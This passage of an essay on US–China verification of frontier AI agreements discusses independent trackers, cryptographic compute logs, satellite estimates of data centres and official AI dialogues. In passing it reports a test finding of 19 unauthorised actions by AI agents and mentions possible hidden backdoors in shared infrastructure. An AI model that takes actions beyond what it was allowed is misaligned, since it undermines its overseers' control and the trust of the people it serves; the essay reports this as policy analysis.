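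Dong also thinks that safety terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy, and that they protect some firms and make export controls look respectable. Anyone who believes this will probably also suspect American calls to slow AI development, because a slowdown agreed today would preserve the American lead. That suspicion could be justified even if the people calling for a slowdown are sincere.

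But Dong's remedy doesn't exclude foreigners. Dong wants third parties to run tests that others can replicate, and verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong also concedes that a safety pledge without outside checks would not reassure Washington, and that verification must assume states may cheat. An American tracker could meet most of these conditions if Chinese scientists had helped to design its tests. Dong does not say who would choose the third parties, and most of the disagreement would be over that choice.

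Dong is a scholar, not a government spokesperson, and Chinese views vary. A colleague at Tsinghua, Xiao Qian (2026), argued in *Foreign Policy* that official talks cannot end the rivalry but could help build technical confidence. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called in February for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, and that China's ambassador in Washington wanted both countries to "check brakes before setting off". In June, People's Daily (2026) accused "some US institutions", companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and "fabricating false narratives". Huxiu describes Beijing as insisting on reciprocity, so that Washington alone doesn't decide what counts as a serious AI threat.

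On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. They include Lu Chuanying, who also contributed to a Tsinghua report on AI that June, and Jeffrey Ding, an American specialist on Chinese technology. The paper draws on past cooperation to explore what verification between the two countries could and could not achieve, then examines how general goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". For example, nobody can check a promise to develop AI responsibly, but an inspector might be able to check that a certain data centre trained no model above an agreed size in March.

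The paper discusses three complementary ways to check such claims: oversight, proof and infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could advance "mutually trusted R&D" on the tools, which differs from seeking an organisation that both already trust. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

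Such tools could include records that are hard to falsify, chips that can confirm what a developer did with them, and protection for whistleblowers, according to the UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The brief adds that developers' own reports cannot replace external checks.

A company could make its records hard to falsify by logging what its chips compute and publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Months later, an inspector can check the log against the fingerprint. More advanced methods can prove a statement about the log, such as that no training run passed a certain size, without revealing the log. The inspector's nationality matters much less than usual, because a Chinese inspector and an American one should get the same result.

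The fingerprint shows that nobody changed the log afterwards, but not that the log was accurate to begin with, or that the company has no second data centre that keeps no log. Satellite images can help find undeclared data centres, so trackers would still be useful even if the technical methods worked perfectly.

### Where the official talks stand

The US and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to verify anything. They held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks took place during that round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Lim and Kok (2026),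 in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

Xi's visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would be in November. The official texts differ slightly. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November", while China's State Council promised an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November".

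Huxiu reported that the November round would be in Shenzhen. In a caption on 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin (2026) still described it as set for that month. Searches found no report that it has taken place.

Reports conflict on whether the incident channel is operating yet. Huxiu's article of 28 September says the channel was still only a concept. A week later the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) quoted Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, an American think tank, as saying he understood it was already operating. The governments could have opened it in between, or Rudd may have been misinformed.

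Even a working channel would not replace a tracker, because it is meant for governments to warn each other after something has gone wrong. Huxiu reports that the governments had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report. In the spring of 2026, according to CNN, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear parts to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the mistake. If Washington alone set the threshold for reporting, it might decide that a boarding that never happened was not an incident.

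Unofficial contacts have a longer history. Lu contributed to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In the Chinese edition, CISS counts 14 rounds of AI talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. Each side has also published three reports on AI terms. The work is slow, but two countries can't compare counts of "training runs" if they mean different things by the phrase. Another report on such contacts, AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), describes a warning experts gave in September that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's cyber operation was a deliberate attack.

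### What jobs could a tracker do?

Listing data centres is the most promising job. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so analysts can estimate a data centre's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. If the equipment can cool 100 megawatts' worth of chips, and each chip, with its share of the server, uses 2 kilowatts, the building can support about 50,000 chips. But the analysts can't see the type of chip, and an older design may do far less work with the same electricity.

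This limit could make the list easier for Beijing to accept. Washington would learn little from a list of only locations and power that its spy satellites had not already shown, and Beijing would get the same information about American sites. Naming the chips as well would be much more harmful to China, because it could help Washington find processors that Chinese companies were not supposed to have. Beijing might respond by blacklisting the list's publisher, as it did TechInsights.

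A list of only very large sites could even reach the fourth level of acceptance, agreement in advance, if each government could correct its own country's entries. Technology would not be the main obstacle. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. A stronger objection is that publishing the coordinates could help an enemy choose targets. The governments could reduce this risk by exchanging the full list privately, but then outsiders could not check it.

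*Reporting on American companies.* Chinese scholars and media already accept this kind of work at the second level, in that they cite the source. Dong's essay opens with a British finding from 4 August, when the AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models in controlled tests. CCTV also relayed CNN's story about the cargo ship. Both findings were unwelcome in the country Beijing would expect the source to protect or support.

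Beijing would be less interested in an American tracker's reassurances about American companies than in its bad news about them. Beijing also has a reason to quote the bad news without formally accepting Epoch as a source of evidence against OpenAI, since Epoch's next report might be about DeepSeek.

A tracker might notice that a Chinese company had quietly doubled a data centre's power supply, and ask Beijing or the company why. It would want the first level, an answer on substance. Beijing has no duty to answer a think tank, and the company would have commercial reasons not to. Beijing might answer more readily if both countries could send the same number of questions each year to a joint office, and if the answers stayed private for a month or two. The MSMT gave governments a chance to respond before it published its report on North Korean workers, and some did.

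A tracker's questions would need an official route to Beijing that didn't make them appear to come from Washington. If the US government had to forward every question, as Russia once demanded for evidence given to the IAEA, the tracker would look like a branch of that government. A joint office that took questions directly from registered trackers in both countries would avoid this problem, but it would still require agreement on which trackers to register.

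Of the tasks a tracker might perform, Beijing is least likely to accept finding violations, and it would have a good technical argument as well as a political one. A satellite can show that a data centre is running but not what it is computing. The same chips can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a company can divide one training run among several sites. An outside tracker would usually be inferring any violation it declared from indirect signs such as electricity use.

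*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "verification" to mean any process or tool that makes one party more confident of another's compliance, so a tracker could contribute without judging whether a country had complied. Its evidence could lead to a question, an unsatisfactory answer could lead to an inspection under agreed rules, and the governments would decide what the results meant. Beijing would probably still object if a foreign think tank could start this process alone, unless a Chinese think tank could start it against an American company.

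### Remedies and their weaknesses

#### Paired trackers

Pairing a Western tracker with a Chinese one sounds like the fairest solution, and Bayes' rule shows what it could and could not achieve. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States is breaking an agreement. The American tracker is lenient: it reports 40% of real American violations and falsely reports a violation in 1% of cases where there is none. The Chinese tracker is quick to accuse: it reports 99% of real violations and falsely reports a violation in 60% of cases where there is none. If their errors are independent, 1,000 cases would look like this:

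| What the trackers report | Cases | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a violation | 45 | 88% |
| Neither reports a violation | 357 | about 0.2% |
| Only the Chinese tracker reports one | 594 | 10% |
| Only the American tracker reports one | 4 | 10% |

When the trackers agree, the observer learns a great deal. But they disagree in about 60% of cases, and each disagreement leaves the observer's estimate unchanged. Conflicting reports cancel out completely with these particular numbers, but any two trackers with strong opposite leanings will often disagree. A pair would therefore work much better if both groups had first agreed on what evidence would count.

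The strongest objection is that the pair would be bad at reporting violations by China. An American tracker can legally accuse an American company, as American journalists often do. A Chinese tracker that accused a Chinese company of breaking an international agreement could get into serious trouble with the authorities, so its silence would not reassure anyone. Only the American tracker would be free to accuse China.

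#### Joint datasets

Chinese and Western researchers could instead build a shared dataset, such as one of large data centres or AI incidents. They would have to settle definitions, and disagreements would emerge early. The work would also be cheap compared with stationing seismologists in Kazakhstan. The Tsinghua and Brookings reports on terminology would be a useful start.

But each partner could leave out its country's most sensitive entries, such as undeclared data centres, which are the entries an agreement would most need. Chinese law could also be an obstacle, since the penalty against TechInsights specifically mentioned sending data. Readers would have to treat the dataset as a list of what both sides were willing to admit. It would still be useful if other trackers remained free to search for what was missing.

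*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that one side could hide backdoors in jointly built infrastructure, though it identifies verification research as one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. Beijing already worries about backdoors in American hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chip designer Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied putting any there.

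#### Chinese replication

A Chinese university could rerun Epoch's calculations at little cost and without a signed agreement. Criticism from Chinese scientists would be more useful to Epoch than no response from a ministry. If the Chinese team got the same result, Beijing could cite its own researchers without mentioning Epoch, much as it began publishing its own air quality readings.

Access to AI models for testing, though, is unequal. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model such as GLM-5.2, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China. A Chinese team checking a comparison might therefore have no authorised way to repeat the tests of American models. Dong's complaint about selective access is strongest here, and American companies could partly answer it by giving a few Chinese academics supervised access.

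A team that found an unexpectedly large Chinese lag might also decide, or be told, not to publish it. The team could reduce this risk by announcing its method and publication date before seeing any results. If the date passed without a paper, readers would at least know that something had gone wrong.

#### A neutral seat

Epoch could open an office in Singapore or Geneva, where Chinese researchers might find it easier to work. But it would still get nearly all its donations from one American grant-maker and need access to American companies' models. Its location is probably the easiest of these ties to change and the one Beijing would care about least. A neutral office would help more if it came with new funders and some Chinese staff, though those staff would still have families and careers in China to think about.

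#### An international body

A body with both countries as members could receive trackers' reports, compare them and put official questions to governments. It would not have to trust any one tracker. Countries outside the rivalry would also get a say, which might matter to governments that use both Chinese and American models.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise research, not to check compliance. China had proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization the month before, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. Washington may be a bigger obstacle to an international monitoring body than Beijing. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A body that only collected evidence would be less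 objectionable than one that made rules, but American officials might fear that it would later start making them.

### Would Washington accept a Chinese tracker?

Washington would probably let a Chinese tracker publish but refuse to give its findings any official role. It has not stopped SCSPI, Peking University's tracker of American aircraft, from publishing, but it sanctioned MizarVision, saying that the firm's images had helped Iran. A Chinese group that counted American data centres might therefore have little trouble unless Washington decided that the count was helping an enemy.

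The political mood between the US and China is poor. Just before an internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Running a foreign company's software is riskier than reading a foreign report, so the order doesn't prove that Washington would ignore Chinese research. But a member of Congress who didn't want DeepSeek on government computers would be very unlikely to let a Beijing institute trigger an inspection of OpenAI.

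Some American experts would oppose even the attempt. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends combining a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. If McGuire is right, a Chinese tracker would exist mainly to help Beijing. But the same suspicion leads Chinese officials to reject American trackers, and an agreement that let only one side act on that suspicion would not last long.

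Identical rules would also affect the two countries unequally. A Chinese tracker could learn a lot about American data centres from planning permits, company filings and local newspapers, while China has tightened foreign access to several of its databases. Chinese AI models are easier to examine than American ones, because most of the leading Chinese models can be downloaded and the leading American models are closed. The two countries could agree to a trade in which Chinese researchers test closed American models under supervision and American researchers get basic records about China's largest data centres. Each government would have to press its own companies to cooperate, and neither is known to have proposed such a trade.
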